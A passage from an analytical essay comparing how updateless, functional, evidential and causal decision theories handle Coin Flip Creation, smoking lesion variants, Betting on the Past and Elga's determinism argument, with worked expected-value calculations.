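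*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by the LessWrong writer AlephNeil, argues that UDT smokes in the smoking lesion problem. AlephNeil draws decision problems as trees, in which some branches depend on chance and others, such as those for Newcomb's predictor, depend on what the player's strategy would be. AlephNeil treats the lesion as ordinary chance, even though it correlates with what the player does. The reasoning is that a lesion which makes people smoke without changing what they want must have written part of their source code in advance. UDT deletes this code before deciding what code to write, which removes the correlation.

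A commenter who otherwise praised the post thought that reframing the problem to get the right answer "seems like cheating". *Did EDT get it right all along?* applies the reading to Coin Flip Creation, where it implies two-boxing, and objects that an agent rewrites its own code because of how it already works, which the coin may also have determined. AlephNeil's reading seems reasonable for a lesion that leaves people with a habit they can overcome by reflecting, but it fails for Omega, who would have foreseen the rewriting. If an agent wipes its code and then takes both boxes, Omega could have made that agent only if the coin landed tails.

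A commenter on Treutlein's post, who had spent years expressing UDT in logical formulas, thought that a selfish UDT agent would one-box. From the problem description, the agent can prove that if it takes one box, the million is in it, and that if it takes both, it gets $1,000, so it takes one. The commenter said that UDT needs conditional statements like these, and that the agent doesn't have to prove that the money is there or that it will take one box.

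These proofs show that the act and the money go together, but not that the money depends on the act. In Troll Bridge, an agent with a similar proof refuses to cross because crossing implies that its axioms are inconsistent. Anyone who thinks that agent is wrong to refuse needs some other reason to trust the proof in Coin Flip Creation.

The third reading comes from Vladimir Nesov. AlephNeil credits him and Dai with developing UDT. Nesov describes the agent as an abstract process that isn't part of any particular world. A world can contain the process by running its program or by including someone who reasons about the process. The agent works out which events this lets it control, compares strategies, and carries out the best one.

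Usually the agent can work out what it controls before it thinks about what to do. Nesov points out that this order sometimes fails. If a predictor can follow only simple reasoning, for example, an agent that reasons in too complicated a way loses its influence over the forecast. In Coin Flip Creation, an agent that one-boxes can't be in the world where the coin landed tails, because Omega would have put a different agent there. The agent is therefore choosing which world to be in, and the world with the million seems better. (Nesov assumes that the agent can't randomise or that Omega punishes it for doing so.)

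| Reading of UDT | Result of one-boxing | Result of two-boxing | Choice of a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the half-written code | $1,000,000 or nothing, with equal probability | $1,001,000 or $1,000, with equal probability | Two boxes |
| Use what the agent can prove | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One box |
| Choose which world to be in | $1,000,000 after heads, and absent after tails | $1,000 after tails, and absent after heads | One box |

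### Whose money counts?

The word "selfish" matters because, under Nesov's reading, the decision affects only which of Omega's two agents can run this agent's procedure.

| Whose money the agent cares about | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Only that of whoever runs its procedure | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| That of everyone Omega creates, equally | $500,500 | $500,500 |

The $500,500 figure is the average of $1,000,000 and $1,000. Treutlein, Nesov and the commenter who used proofs agree that an agent that cares equally about everyone should be indifferent.

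An agent could also give other people's money a weight *w* between 0 and 1. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 + $1,000*w* and two-boxing $1,000 + $1,000,000*w*. One-boxing is better by $999,000 × (1 − *w*), so any preference for money going to its own procedure is enough to favor one-boxing. Nesov adds that even an altruist might prefer to have the million itself if the agent in the other world, which runs a different decision theory, would use it less well.

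The first row of the table assumes that a selfish agent cares about whoever runs its procedure. It might instead care about the particular body that Omega has made. If Omega had made that body after tails, it would have ended up with $1,000 whatever FDT or UDT recommended, since Omega would have given it some other two-boxing procedure. Before the flip, the body's expected payoff is therefore $500,500 either way. People don't ordinarily distinguish between body and procedure when they think about their own interests, because they rarely have to imagine someone else's way of thinking in their own head. The case for one-boxing under Nesov's reading depends on the agent identifying with its procedure.

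If Omega tells the agent which way it was built, Nesov says that the agent should act as Omega intended, because this lets it exist in both worlds. If the agent assigns zero value to a world in which it doesn't exist, acting as intended is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500, while always one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, so Nesov's advice is better by $500. But if the agent averages only over the worlds in which it exists, always one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and acting as intended is still worth $500,500.

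The two methods rank the policies in opposite orders, though both favour one-boxing in the original problem. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) distinguishes what an agent should believe about its place in the world from what quantity it should then maximise. Here the agent has to settle both questions before "choose the better policy" has a definite meaning.

### The case for two-boxing

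Another commenter on Treutlein's post defends two-boxing on behalf of FDT. If the coin landed tails, Omega may have installed FDT, which takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Following EDT instead wouldn't have helped, because Omega would still have made the agent a two-boxer. If the coin landed heads, the agent one-boxes and gets the million, but it isn't running FDT. The commenter concludes that FDT has made no mistake, because choosing two boxes didn't make the coin land tails and the agent's decision is "completely redundant".

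This is right about the coin. But if the decision is redundant, two-boxing isn't better than one-boxing either. FDT gains $1,000 by two-boxing only compared with an agent that one-boxes after tails, and Omega doesn't make such agents.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar comparison in Newcomb's problem. They say that imagining a different act while the agent's function stays the same is like imagining a working calculator that shows the wrong answer. For an FDT agent to one-box after tails, it seems Omega would have to make a similar error. A defender can correctly reply that Omega's accuracy connects FDT's output to where Omega installs FDT, not to the money, so one-boxing creates no extra wealth. But this supports indifference better than it supports two-boxing.

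Other defenders go further and say that a procedure affected by a lesion isn't FDT at all. FDT is a precisely specified function, so if something in an agent inclines it to smoke regardless of what that function recommends, the agent is running a different procedure. On this view, asking what FDT would do if it had the lesion is a confusion, because a function can't have a lesion.

The point is fair when a lesion overrides the agent's decision or distorts its weighing of reasons, because the agent then does something other than what FDT recommends. It doesn't apply to Omega's method, because Omega doesn't need to alter FDT. If FDT two-boxes, Omega can leave it out after heads and, after tails, install it exactly as Yudkowsky and Soares define it.

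The objection also creates a problem even where it applies. No human runs FDT exactly, so if the theory covered only agents who do, it would give people no guidance. Levinstein and Soares avoid this problem in Murder Lesion by asking what FDT should recommend when it controls only some of a person's acts.

### Does UDT turn into updateless EDT?

In his reply to Nesov, Treutlein suggests that the same reasoning applies to the ordinary smoking lesion. By not smoking, a UDT agent would become more likely to exist in a world where it lacks the gene. He guesses that a UDT agent that takes this into account would act on conditional probabilities, as EDT does. UDT would then be equivalent to updateless EDT in this case and possibly in all cases. He would welcome this, because updateless EDT seems easier to formalise. Nesov clarifies in response that the algorithm's own choices, not its programmer's,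 affect where it exists, but he doesn't say whether he accepts the equivalence.

*Updateless Decision Theory* says that UDT already evaluates consequences the way EDT does. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention an evidential version of FDT, which would condition on the function's output instead of intervening on it. They don't adopt it because they lack a definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is a logically false statement.

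We can test the suggestion by writing it as a formula. Let K be the hidden fact, such as the lesion or the result of the coin flip. Let g(a, K) be the probability that K gives someone a procedure whose output is *a*. An agent that counts only the worlds in which its procedure could exist assigns K this probability if it outputs *a*:

P(K | a) = P(K) × g(a, K) / Σ P(K′) × g(a, K′)

The sum runs over all possible hidden facts K′. In Coin Flip Creation, g is 1 for one-boxing after heads and 0 for one-boxing after tails, so an agent that one-boxes is certain of heads, which is also EDT's answer.

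In the ordinary lesion case, suppose that the lesion selects procedures based on whether they recommend smoking, and that 80% of carriers and 20% of other people receive one that does. The formula then gives the same probabilities and scores as EDT, with −40 for smoking and −5.9 for abstaining. A UDT agent that cares only about people running its own procedure therefore abstains.

In this version, abstaining doesn't prevent any cancer. Every 1,000 people still include 320 smokers and 680 abstainers, and 200 of the 1,000 still get the disease. The evidential verdict is therefore about which of these people it is better to be. A UDT agent that cares about everyone is indifferent, because average utility is −16.8 however the procedures are assigned.

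It is hard to see how a real lesion could select procedures for their output. A gene can affect how a brain develops, but its presence doesn't depend on a prediction of what that brain will conclude about a particular problem. Omega can select for output, and the survey in Dai's analysis of the two-boxing gene in effect does too, because people's decisions determined which gene Omega looked for. If a gene instead affects the structure of the procedure, as with G and H above, g is the same for every output. An agent that knows its procedure then learns nothing more from the procedure's recommendation, so UDT smokes.

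Treutlein argues that choosing not to smoke must affect where UDT agents exist, since otherwise no study could find a correlation between their genes and their smoking. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the lesion, a study could find that correlation without any such effect. Everyone follows FDT, but the lesion gives carriers a utility function that values smoking, so all carriers smoke and nobody else does. Carriers would have this utility function even if they chose not to smoke, so counting where it exists gives them no reason to abstain.

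This also distinguishes the reasoning Treutlein describes from updateless EDT. A smoke-lover among Demski's robots would smoke if it counted the places where its own procedure exists, because that procedure exists only in robots that the hunter will destroy. Under updateless EDT the same robot almost always abstains, because choosing to smoke would be evidence about its type. The two approaches would agree if the robot instead counted the places where any procedure with a given output exists. A robot that can't identify its own procedure might have to count this way, which is the difficulty that arose earlier in FDT's calculation.

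Treutlein also applies his suggestion to a problem by Soares with a red box and a green box, in which taking the green box indicates that gamma rays have hit the agent. He reasons that UDT agents who choose green must be missing from the worlds without gamma rays, so UDT should choose red. He says he has to assume this if he knows nothing more about the case.

The assumption looks wrong once we know how the rays work. If they strike rarely and only reverse a decision the agent has already made, as in the cosmic ray problem, the other worlds can still contain agents who choose green, and nearly all of those agents take the green box without being hit. Updateless EDT would also choose green if that box held more money and the agent conditioned on its function's output. Treutlein's answer here is therefore closer to ordinary EDT, which conditions on the act.

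The equivalence has better support when somebody simulates the agent, because there is then more than one place where the agent might be. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, starts, as Neal does, from the agent's uncertainty about whether it is the simulation, and argues that this uncertainty makes the agent's reasoning "more updateless". A lesion involves no simulation, so the argument doesn't extend to the ordinary case, or to Coin Flip Creation as Treutlein first describes it.

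Treutlein also allows that the people in the smoking study may have followed a different decision theory from the agent, or may not have known about the correlation. In that case he expects UDT to smoke. He expects EDT to smoke too, because an EDT agent that conditions on these differences no longer belongs to the group the study describes.

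## Does any theory give coherent verdicts across the whole range of cases?

Many of the verdicts so far depend on how the common cause works. The table below orders the main cases from a craving that the agent can feel to a full simulation of the agent. The verdicts in the two robot cases are for smoke-lovers.

| Common cause | EDT | CDT | FDT | UDT | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lesion that acts only through a felt craving | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Slips are unrelated to the lesion |
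| A lesion that also makes people give in | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | The agent can't tell beforehand whether it will give in, and the lesion acts after the function has produced its output |
| A hidden utility function, Demski's payoffs | Mostly abstain | Smoke | Smoke | Depends on the reading | An FDT robot can set the output of its own function without identifying it |
| A hidden utility function, Treutlein's payoffs | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke-lovers usually smoke |
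| A lesion that installs a function because of its structure | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | The agent recognises its function, and slips are unrelated to the lesion |
| A coin that decides which procedure Omega installs | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes on the usual reading | Depends on the reading | FDT holds fixed which procedure Omega installed |
| The same coin, followed by a simulation | One box | Two boxes | One box | One box | The CDT agent is sure that it isn't the simulation |

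CDT's advice varies least across the cases. It recommends smoking or taking both boxes in every case except Treutlein's robot case, where smoke-lovers give weight to an outcome that can't happen to them.

EDT's advice depends on what the agent can find out before it acts. The three lesions in the table could cause the same amount of cancer, yet EDT recommends abstaining only for the second, because that is the only case in which the agent would learn something new from smoking.

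FDT's advice depends on whether anything besides the agent computes the agent's function, and its defenders disagree about how to apply this to the coin.

### Mixing the coin with the simulation

The last two cases differ only in how Omega fills the box, so we can mix them and see how each theory's verdict changes from one case to the other. None of the works discussed here describes this mixture, so we calculated the figures ourselves from Treutlein's payoffs.

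Omega flips a coin and builds the agent as before. With probability λ, it then simulates the agent and puts in the million only if the simulated agent takes one box. Otherwise, it puts in the million only if the coin landed heads. The agent knows λ but not which method Omega used.

λ makes no difference to an EDT agent, because under either method one-boxing goes with $1,000,000 and two-boxing with $1,000. It makes no difference to a CDT agent either, because the agent can't affect a simulation that has already finished. CDT's scores stay at $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

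Suppose that FDT holds fixed both the coin and the procedure that Omega installed. If Omega simulates the agent, the output of the agent's function determines whether the million is there. If Omega relies on the coin, the chance is 0.5 whatever the output. FDT therefore scores the acts as follows:

One-boxing: 1,000,000λ + 500,000(1 − λ)

Two-boxing: 1,000λ + 501,000(1 − λ)

One-boxing is better by $1,000,000λ − $1,000, so FDT recommends it once λ is above 0.001.

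| λ | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.01 | $505,000 | $496,000 |
| 0.5 | $750,000 | $251,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

(If FDT may also vary which procedure Omega installs, it agrees with EDT and takes one box at every λ.)

FDT's advice reverses between a λ of 0.0009 and one of 0.0011. The reversal is only a weak objection to FDT, because an agent that picks the wrong act at either value loses just $100 in expectation. The two acts' scores change smoothly with λ and cross between those values. Any theory that compares expected utilities has such crossing points. EDT switches from smoking to abstaining when smoking raises the probability of the lesion by more than 0.1. Even CDT would switch in this mixture, at a λ of about 0.002, if the agent thought it was equally likely to be the simulated agent or the real one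 whenever Omega ran a simulation.

The mixture is easy for FDT because a simulation clearly computes the agent's function and a coin clearly doesn't, and λ measures the agent's uncertainty about which one Omega used. It is harder to say what FDT recommends if Omega uses a single method that lies between a coin and a simulation.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes a series of ways the money could get into the box. In the first, a physical process S, like the lesion, both gives people a tendency to take one box and causes the money to be there. Under FDT this is a mere correlation, so the recommendation is to take both boxes. In the second, another agent looks at S and puts the money in if S will make the person a one-boxer. Because someone is now making a prediction, FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. MacAskill then imagines observers who understand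 less and less of what they are doing, or versions of S that gradually become more like a predictor. FDT's recommendation has to change at some point between these cases, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical difference could matter so much.

A reply on LessWrong, *The omnizoid heighn FDT debate 5*, argues that the advice doesn't change when the observer first appears, because the observer looks at the lesion and not at the person's brain, so the observer's action doesn't depend on the output of the person's function. The reply also considers an observer who can infer the person's decision procedure from S alone. The reply may be right about the first observer, but FDT still needs a rule for observers between these two.

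A defender of FDT could let the agent be unsure whether a process computes its function, and treat that uncertainty like λ. FDT's scores would then change smoothly along MacAskill's series, but FDT would become very sensitive to small doubts. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion, smoking is worth $1,000 and having the lesion costs $980,000 in expectation. An FDT agent that saw even a 0.2% chance that the lesion computed its function would have to abstain.

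The agent's uncertainty also requires a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs, and MacAskill argues that there is no such objective fact. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours would show none, and none wherever ours would show one. If the sign means what it means to us, the calculator computes the negative of each answer. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same answers as ours in a different notation. Nothing inside the calculator determines which description is correct. If MacAskill is right, a 0.2% chance that a lesion computes one's function has no clear meaning.

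This complaint is more serious than the one about a reversal at λ = 0.001. It applies even when λ is 0, because Omega has to reason about the agent's function before it can build a one-boxer. EDT and CDT also need inputs that are hard to specify, such as which population an agent belongs to and what causes what, but few people doubt that there is a fact about whether a lesion causes cancer.

### When the whole past is the common cause

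Omega's coin determines how one agent reasons. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the universe yesterday determine how every agent reasons and acts. Arif Ahmed turned this into an objection to CDT with a case called Betting on the Past.

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P, written on a slip of paper in his pocket. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a version in which the agent is certain that determinism is true. P is the proposition that the laws and the state of the universe at noon yesterday made it inevitable that the agent would take Bet 2.

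| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

If the agent takes Bet 2, P is true and the agent wins $1. If it takes Bet 1, P is false and the agent loses $1. EDT therefore recommends Bet 2. A CDT agent reasons that it can't affect the past or the laws. If it gives P a probability of *p*, it values Bet 1 at 11*p* − 1 and Bet 2 at 11*p* − 10, so it takes Bet 1 whatever *p* is. It does this even though it can work out that anyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1.

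Coin Flip Creation has the same structure. In both problems, one act is better whichever way the hidden fact turns out, but neither the best nor the worst of the four outcomes can occur. An agent therefore gets the third-best outcome by choosing the dominant act and the second-best by choosing the other. Someone who thinks that Omega's agent should take both boxes must also accept Bet 1 or find a relevant difference between the two problems.

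FDT may be able to distinguish P from the coin because only P is about the agent's own choice. P is true if the past leads the agent's function to output "Bet 2", so it seems natural to let P vary with the function's output while the coin stays fixed. On this reading, an FDT agent takes Bet 2 and can still take both boxes from Omega.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, try to stop the agent from taking Bet 1 by making a small change to CDT. When evaluating an act, the agent ignores an outcome if it is certain that reaching it through that act would break the laws of nature. The agent therefore ignores winning Bet 1 and losing Bet 2, and so takes Bet 2.

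Kment replies by adding a coin that landed yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. P is now the proposition that the past and the laws make the agent keep its arm down. Raising the arm wins $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If the agent raises its arm, P is false, so it wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If it keeps its arm down, P is true, so it wins if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance. But the laws allow either act to go with winning or losing, so Sandgren and Williamson's agent has no outcome to ignore and raises its arm, as an ordinary CDT agent does.

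### Elga's two questions

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, raises a more general problem with two questions. The first is whether you must say yes when asked if some deterministic theory D is true, given that you are confident it is and care only about speaking the truth. The second is whether you must take two boxes when, as in Newcomb's problem, doing so is better no matter what the facts you can't affect are. A defender of CDT will want to answer yes to both.

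Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, restates Elga's argument with two decisions about raising a hand. In the first, the agent bets that D is true by raising its hand, or makes an equal bet that D is false by keeping it down. The second is a Newcomb problem about H, the proposition that the world began in a way that, under D, leads the agent to raise its hand. The agent gets a large prize if H is true, whatever it does, and a small extra prize for keeping its hand down.

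Write P_up for the probabilities that the agent uses when it supposes that it raises its hand, and P_down for those it uses when it supposes that it doesn't. Elga assumes that neither supposition gives any probability to combinations that D rules out. If the hand goes up and D is true, then H is true. If the hand stays down and H is true, then D is false. We can rearrange his proof into a chain:

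P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D)

The first and last steps follow from what D rules out. The middle step must hold for the agent to keep its hand down in the second problem no matter how small the extra prize is. But the agent will bet on D in the first problem only if P_up(D) is greater than P_down(not D), which contradicts the chain.

The proof covers every theory that evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it. EDT is one of them, and it avoids the problem by one-boxing. Elga concludes that defenders of CDT must either answer no to one of the questions or give up theories of this form.

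Fusco replies that the agent may have different beliefs in the two problems by the time it acts. The prizes affect what the agent expects to do, which affects what it believes about the past. In one of her examples, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected it to go there. An agent that starts out 75% sure of staying values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. It becomes surer that it will stay, and stays. In another problem, the predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if she expected it to stay, and there is an extra $5 in Secaucus. Starting from the same beliefs, the agent goes to Secaucus and becomes confident that the predictor expected it to.

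Elga's proof shows that no single set of final beliefs supports both of the choices that CDT's defenders want, but it leaves open whether an agent with one set of *initial* beliefs can make both. If the agent faces both decisions at once, Fusco adds the prizes together. For example, if betting correctly on D wins $2,000 and keeping the hand down wins an extra $1,000, keeping it down is no longer better in every case, so CDT isn't committed to it.

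This seems to answer Elga, but it doesn't help with Betting on the Past. Bet 1 scores $9 more than Bet 2 for every value of *p*, so CDT recommends Bet 1 whatever the agent expects itself to do. As a CDT agent becomes sure that it will take Bet 1, it also becomes sure that it will lose $1, but it still prefers Bet 1 because it thinks it would lose $10 by switching.

James Joyce defends CDT in another way. He argues that an agent doesn't really face a choice if the past and the laws have already settled its act, so it should consider only the possibility that they haven't. This may appeal to readers who thought that Omega's agents had nothing to decide.

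Kment objects that the past could determine an act by determining that the agent makes a genuine decision to perform it. He also describes a bet on determinism itself. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, an agent almost certain of determinism would bet against it to win $1, which is hard to accept.

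### Kment's combined rule

Kment wants a rule that handles both Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's bets. He thinks an agent should hold fixed all the facts that its decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluate each act on the assumption that these facts leave the act possible.

He proves that this amounts to following EDT if the agent is certain that facts beyond its influence determine its act, and CDT if it is certain that they don't. An agent that is unsure takes a weighted average. Let Det be the hypothesis that such facts determine the act:

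U(a) = P(Det | a is possible) × EDT score + P(not Det | a is possible) × CDT score

The agent works out the EDT score assuming that Det is true, and the CDT score assuming that it is false. In Betting on the Past, Det is certain. Bet 1 is possible only if P is false, so it scores −$1. Bet 2 is possible only if P is true, so it scores +$1, and the agent takes it.

In Coin Flip Creation, the agent's decision affects neither the coin nor how Omega built the agent. If the coin and the agent's design determine what the agent does, one-boxing is possible only after heads and two-boxing only after tails. One-boxing then scores $1,000,000 and two-boxing scores $1,000, so Kment's rule recommends one box. If Omega gave the agent only a strong tendency, both acts are possible after either result. The chance that the million is there then stays at 0.5 whichever act the agent chooses, so the rule recommends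 two boxes.

An agent might not know which of these Omega did. Let *d* be the probability it gives to Det, and suppose that *d* doesn't depend on the coin. Given that one-boxing is possible, the probability of heads is 1/(2 − *d*). Given that two-boxing is possible, it is (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). The scores are:

One-boxing: 1,000,000 / (2 − d)

Two-boxing: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − d) / (2 − d)

One-boxing scores higher once *d* is above about 0.002. At *d* = 0.5, it scores about $667,000, against $334,000 for two-boxing.

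These scores change smoothly with *d*, as FDT's did with λ, but not with the strength of the tendency. Suppose the agent knows that Omega gave it a 99.99% chance of acting as intended. One-boxing then scores $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Both scores stay the same at 99.9999%, but at certainty one-boxing jumps to $1,000,000 and two-boxing drops to $1,000. EDT's scores barely change between 99.99% and certainty.

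Kment discusses the same objection for Newcomb's problem. He replies that the agent should assess each act on the assumption that it is possible, and that the resulting probabilities change abruptly when the agent becomes certain of Det. We should therefore expect the scores to change abruptly too. This explains the jump but doesn't make it harmless. When FDT's advice reversed, the agent had almost nothing to lose by getting it wrong. Here the scores change by about half a million dollars because of a difference that would almost never show in anyone's behaviour.

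Kment's rule can also repeat an unpopular verdict of EDT's. When a lesion makes people more likely to give in to a craving, EDT recommends that someone with the craving abstain. Suppose that 90% of carriers and 30% of others give in, whether or not the past determines what people do. By the method used for Omega's agent, Kment's rule then also recommends abstaining if the person gives determinism a probability above about 0.29. The rule can therefore require two people with the same craving and the same medical evidence to act differently because they disagree about determinism.

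Kment's answer to Elga's first question is surprising too. He describes an agent that is 70% sure of a deterministic theory. There is a 60% chance that the theory is true and the past makes the agent deny it, a 10% chance that it is true and the past makes the agent affirm it, and a 30% chance that it is false and nothing determines what the agent says.

If the agent supposes that it affirms the theory, it has to set aside the 60%, and the probability that it speaks truly is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If it supposes that it denies the theory, it sets aside the 10%, and the probability is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. Kment concludes that the agent should deny a theory it thinks is probably true, even though it cares only about the truth. He finds this plausible on reflection, but readers less attached to his rule may take it as a reason to look for another.

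### Should a theory match intuitions or follow from a reason?

Much of this debate uses verdicts as evidence. Ahmed expects readers to see that taking Bet 1 is a mistake. Treutlein hopes they will want to take one box from Omega, and Kment looks for an account that "gets both Newcomb and Ahmed cases right". On this approach, a theory is coherent if it reproduces the verdicts we are most confident about.

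DiGiovanni (2026) rejects this approach in *How to not do decision theory backwards*. He imagines a clever friend who hasn't worked out the odds of a casino game because he found the rules too complicated, but plays it anyway. The friend finds it intuitive that he should play, so he assigns high probabilities to the outcomes where he wins. DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists make a similar mistake when they choose a theory because it gives the verdicts they started with.

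In his view, to judge that one should do something is to judge that one has decisive reasons to do it. Any support for this verdict has to come from those reasons, so the verdict can't add support of its own. It can still help us discover what the reasons are. We should then ask whether each reason is compelling in itself and fits with the others we accept.

Like most people, DiGiovanni has a strong intuition that one should smoke in the smoking lesion case. The intuition seems to rest on the idea that a decision shouldn't aim at producing good news. But he also thinks he should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of himself, because logic guarantees that the copy will do whatever he does. This sounds like aiming at good news too. He suggests asking whether the guarantee can justify cooperating without appealing to good news. If it can't, and the independent case for EDT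 is strong enough, he might have to give up his objection to aiming at good news.

FDT offers another way, by identifying the decision-maker with every copy of its algorithm. DiGiovanni has no objection to this if there are good independent arguments for it, but he feels that he is a human being and not an algorithm. He suspects that many of FDT's supporters adopt this view of the agent because it lets them cooperate with their copies. A UDT agent might likewise take one box in Coin Flip Creation because it identifies with its procedure and not with the body Omega made, which raises the same question of whether there are independent arguments for that identification.

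One might answer that a strong intuition can track reasons we haven't yet put into words. DiGiovanni allows that this is possible, but thinks we need evidence that our intuitions are reliable in this way. Chess players find out who won, but people who judge Newcomb problems get no comparable feedback. DiGiovanni would change his mind if well-designed studies showed that people's intuitions about decisions had often anticipated good reasons they found only later.

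EDT and CDT do better by his standard than they do when judged against intuitions. Each gives at least one verdict in the table that many people dislike, but it gives that verdict for the same reason as its others. Kment's rule also does fairly well, even though Kment appeals to cases. He argues independently that we should defer to a better-informed version of ourselves, one who knows all the facts that our decision can't affect. Such a person would never consider an act in circumstances that rule it out.

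We still need cases, because they can expose ambiguities in a principle. DiGiovanni's example of a reason that needs no further support is that you should prefer A to B "If A would certainly cause better consequences than B". It is unclear what this principle recommends in Betting on the Past. Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, which seems to favour Bet 1. But an agent who takes Bet 1 is certain to lose $1, and an agent who takes Bet 2 is certain to win $1. Before Ahmed described the bet, someone could have accepted the principle without noticing that it had two readings.

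DiGiovanni can say that the bet has helped us discover a reason, which is how he thinks cases should be used. But we then have to choose between the two readings, and it is hard to see how to do that without relying partly on how bad it seems to accept a bet we know we will lose.
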